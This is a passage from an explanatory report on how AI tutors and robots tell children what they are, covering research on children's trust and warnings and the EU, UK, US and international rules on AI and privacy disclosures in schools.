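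The study also raises a problem for questionnaires about trust. One pupil aged between 10 and 13 called both chatbots "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do, even though one was meant to give wrong answers. A child who agrees that "Nao is trustworthy" may mean either that the robot tells the truth or that it works as intended.

### Skipped text, stale warnings and colder tutors

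Children have a reason to check a tool if they know what it is and where it fails, and the robot experiments show that 8- to 10-year-olds can take in this information. The practical objections are about children using the tool with nobody beside them.

Children may skip the text, as some pupils who tried the Belgian maths site did until researchers asked them to read it. In the 2020 robot experiment, an adult said the message aloud, so the children could hardly miss it. Research that doesn't focus on children also gives reason for caution. Participants in *Here's looking at you, robot* (2023) paid attention to a robot's gaze and speech, but its transparency cues did not correlate with their trust in it. In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026), explanatory notes made viewers only 2.9 percentage points better at judging whether a person was operating the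 robot remotely. The reading tutor should therefore say its most important lines aloud, and a teacher could go through the card with the class once.

Warnings may also become less effective when children see them every day. This is plausible, but it seems no one has studied it in children's AI tools. The 2020 experiment can't show whether this happens, because each child met the robot once and heard 14 different remarks, most of them about something that had just happened.

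That suggests showing a warning only when it applies. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners accepted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. The tutor could do the same by adding "I may have misheard this word" when the recogniser's confidence score is low, but the designer has to choose the cut-off carefully. Suppose a child reads 200 words and the recogniser gets 10 wrong. A cautious setting might flag 60 words and catch all 10 errors, but five out of six warnings would be false alarms. A stricter setting might flag 12 words and catch eight errors, so two out of three warnings would be right. The child would probably take the stricter setting's warnings more seriously, but it would miss two errors.

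The worry about engagement also has some support. *Can You Help Me* (2026) notes that children's interest in educational robots declines over time, and that preschoolers persist longer at a task if they think they are working with someone. A tutor that keeps reminding children it is only a program could weaken that sense of working with someone. The teenagers' preference for the relational chatbot and the loss of closeness in the 2023 robot experiment are consistent with this worry. But none of these disclosure studies measured whether children practised or learned less, and in the 2020 experiment the children who heard what Nao lacked still rated their closeness to it at 3.75 out of 5.

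Designers can also keep a tutor likeable without pretending it has feelings. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a review of earlier research, found that children felt closer to robots that were more responsive. A reading tutor can wait while a child works out a long word, resume the story where it stopped yesterday, and tell the child when they read "through" correctly after earlier mistakes, without saying it is proud of them.

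## What must tools disclose to children under law and official guidance?

The invented company behind the reading tutor could choose what to put on its card. If it sold the tutor in the European Union, the law would require some of those lines, such as the one saying that the tutor is a computer program and the ones about voice recordings. Nobody would have to tell the child about the tutor's trouble with accents. Much of what companies must disclose by law goes to schools, parents or regulators rather than to children, and some of the European rules for education won't apply until December 2027.

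### Privacy information in a child's language

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires whoever decides why and how to use someone's personal data to tell that person what they collect, why, how long they keep it and who receives it. Article 12 requires clear and plain language, "in particular for any information addressed specifically to a child". The preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties, says a child should be able to understand the language easily. In 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined TikTok €750,000 because its privacy statement for Dutch users, many of them young children, was only in English.

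In a classroom, this duty usually falls on the school, which decides why pupils use a tool, while the company handles the data on the school's behalf. If the company also uses pupils' answers for its own purposes, such as training a new model, it is generally responsible for that use.

The GDPR requires much less explanation of how a model reaches its results. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing a child's next fractions exercise is very unlikely to have such effects.

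### Telling children that they are dealing with an AI

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a separate rule for chatbots, talking toys and other systems that interact directly with people. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design these systems so that users learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The rule also covers free and open-source tools. It exempts systems used only for scientific research, which include many of the prototypes in studies with children. A prototype loses this exemption when a school adopts it for ordinary lessons.

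The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that a notice children may see must be child-friendly, suited to their age and easy to understand, including for children with disabilities. They also say that companies can't hide the notice in the terms and conditions, and that it isn't enough to call a chatbot an "assistant" or to write "this system uses LLMs" (large language models). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

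One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but the European Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary for children. It does not say how often they should appear, and it warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring constant notices. A chatbot must also identify itself as an AI whenever a user asks what it is or seems confused about it.

Companies can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, but this exception is narrow under the guidelines. A chatbot open to the general public, including children, still needs a notice, and so does a lifelike robot pet. A computer-controlled character in a single-player game may not need one, because no other person could be playing.

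The rule doesn't cover some learning software. The guidelines list recommender systems among those that don't interact directly with people, so a website like Wiski that only picks the next maths exercise would not need an AI notice. If it also discussed the pupil's mistakes in a chat, the chat would need one. The rule also doesn't apply if a person properly reviews the AI's messages and sends them as the pupil's main contact. Pupils in an arrangement like the British LearnLM trial, where human tutors checked the AI's drafts, could therefore receive help written mostly by an AI without knowing it.

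The required notice is also very short. It must make clear that the other party is artificial and not human, but it needn't mention that a program has no feelings or can be wrong. This is more like introducing a robot as a machine than giving the detailed remarks used in the Dutch robot experiment, so it may do little to change what a child believes.

### High-risk uses in schools

The AI Act has stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk, including some in education. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring as an example. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* summarises the education category as systems that determine access to education, evaluate learning outcomes or monitor students' behaviour during assessments.

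The second of these could include much ordinary learning software. The Act's list, Annex III, mentions learning outcomes used "to steer the learning process", which fairly describes a program that estimates a pupil's skills and picks exercises to match. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a detailed learner model may well count as profiling.

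The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for educational uses to 2 December 2027 because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to an updated timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

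From December 2027, most of the information these rules require will go to the school. For instance, the provider will have to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits. A school that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people, including pupils, will have to tell them it is doing so.

If a company has already put a system on the market by 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once the company makes significant changes to the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities, which would probably include many state schools, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. In 2031, a private school could therefore still be using an unchanged AI tutor from 2027 that these rules do not cover.

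### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* comes closest to the "why" explanations that researchers have tested on maths websites. It lets people ask a school, or another organisation using a high-risk system listed in Annex III, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies when the decision is based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

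Suppose a school puts a ten-year-old in the lower maths set for a year, mainly because a tutoring program rated the child's skills as weak. The child, in practice probably with a parent, could ask why, and the school would have to explain how much the rating counted and what else it considered, such as a written test. The child wouldn't have this right when the program chooses a single exercise, because too little depends on that choice.

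It is unclear whether families can use the Article 86 right yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which postpones only three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 isn't in any of them, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that makes a system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a school could argue that no program will legally be high-risk until December 2027. A parent could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. No court seems to have ruled on this. Even after 2027, a school using an old, unchanged program might argue that the exception for older products covers this right too.

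### Advice by age in the United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR's rule on plain language for children. Its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, added detail in the Children's Code, which companies have had to take into account since September 2021. The code is statutory, so courts and the regulator must consider it where relevant. A company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it has followed data-protection law, though breaking the code isn't itself an offence.

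Under the code's transparency standard, privacy information should be concise, prominent and in language suited to the child's age. Tools should also give "bite-sized" explanations when a new use of data begins. For example, when a child first turns on the microphone, an AI tutor could explain what happens to voice recordings.

The advice differs by age group:

- For children up to 5, companies should write the full information for parents and use audio or video to tell the child to leave privacy settings alone or get help from an adult.
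- For ages 6 to 9, they should add cartoons, video or audio that explain the basics of the service and of online privacy, along with material for parents to use with the child.
- For ages 10 to 12, they should let the child choose between written and audiovisual versions, and switch to simpler or more detailed ones.
- From 13, the information can address teenagers more directly, and from 16 it can come closer to what adults get.

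This is more practical than anything in the EU's laws, and the option to switch versions is sensible because ten-year-olds read at very different levels. But the code covers personal data rather than AI itself, so a company could follow it without explaining what a model is. The code also mostly doesn't apply to a company that supplies a tool through a school and uses pupils' data only as the school instructs, though the school still has its own duty to inform pupils.

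The Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI, updated in January 2026, are aimed at products for schools in England. Under the standards, products should present a privacy notice at regular intervals, in formats and language suited to the pupils' age. When a product blocks harmful content, it should explain why in words the pupil can understand. The standards also discourage products from presenting themselves as human-like. They are guidance, not law, but a school can refuse to buy a product that doesn't meet them.

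### Companion chatbots in the United States

Some American states regulate companion chatbots, but these laws cover only a few educational tools. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, an operator that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI. By default, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires similar notices for users of any age.

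A tutor that only teaches fractions probably isn't a companion under either law. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. A tutor with a name and a personality that remembers a child's quarrels with friends might qualify, even if its maker sells it as maths software. Most lessons would end before the timed reminder appeared, so a child who uses the tutor for 45 minutes a day would never see it.

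### International guidance

UNICEF and UNESCO can't impose duties on companies, but governments may draw on their advice. The third version of UNICEF's guidance on AI and children (December 2025) has a single requirement for transparency, explainability and accountability. The second version (2021) said more directly that children who interact with an AI system should get an age-appropriate explanation of how it works and how it uses their information. That goes beyond the European notice, which needn't explain how the system works.

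UNESCO's AI competency framework for students (2024) is written for curriculum planners and describes 12 competencies, from a basic grasp of AI and its ethics to designing AI systems. A government that follows it would teach children to ask what a tool does with their data and why, but the framework would not require the tool's maker to answer.

### A mathematics tutor for ten-year-olds

Suppose a company sells schools a tutor that chats with ten-year-olds about fractions, estimates their skills, picks their exercises and reports to their teacher. The table lists what the child must be told.

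| What the child must be told | Rule | Who must do it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor is an AI | AI Act, Article 50(1) | the company | binding in the EU |
| Which personal data it collects, why, for how long and who receives them | GDPR or its UK version | usually the school | binding in the EU and UK |
| The school uses AI to make or help make decisions about the child | AI Act, Article 26(11) | the school | from December 2027, if the tutor is high-risk |
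| If the child asks, the AI's role in a serious decision and the decision's main elements | AI Act, Article 86 | the school | formally in force in the EU, but its effect is disputed |

If the company sold the tutor directly to British families, the Children's Code would also apply, and the child should get a choice of formats. Parents in the EU may have a right under consumer law to know before they buy that the product relies on AI, since the European Commission thinks this can be one of the product's main characteristics.

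Some practices are illegal even if the child is told about them. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A school therefore can't use an AI tutor that analyses pupils' faces for signs of boredom.

None of these rules requires the tutor to explain why it chose today's exercise, or to show the child its estimate of their skills without being asked. The child could request a copy of their personal data, which would probably include the estimate, but few ten-year-olds will know they can. The company doesn't have to tell the child how often the tutor gets the maths wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model behind the tutor has to publish a summary of the training data, but it doesn't have to be written so that a ten-year-old could understand it.

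None of these rules requires evidence that children understood what they were told. The Children's Code comes closest by recommending that companies test the information with users or record why they didn't. A company that follows this advice may learn whether pupils understand its privacy notice, but it doesn't have to find out whether they know how the tutor works. The EU has even relaxed its rule for adults. Companies and schools once had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Since July 2026, they have only had to help staff learn about it, and the European Parliament and Council added that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy".
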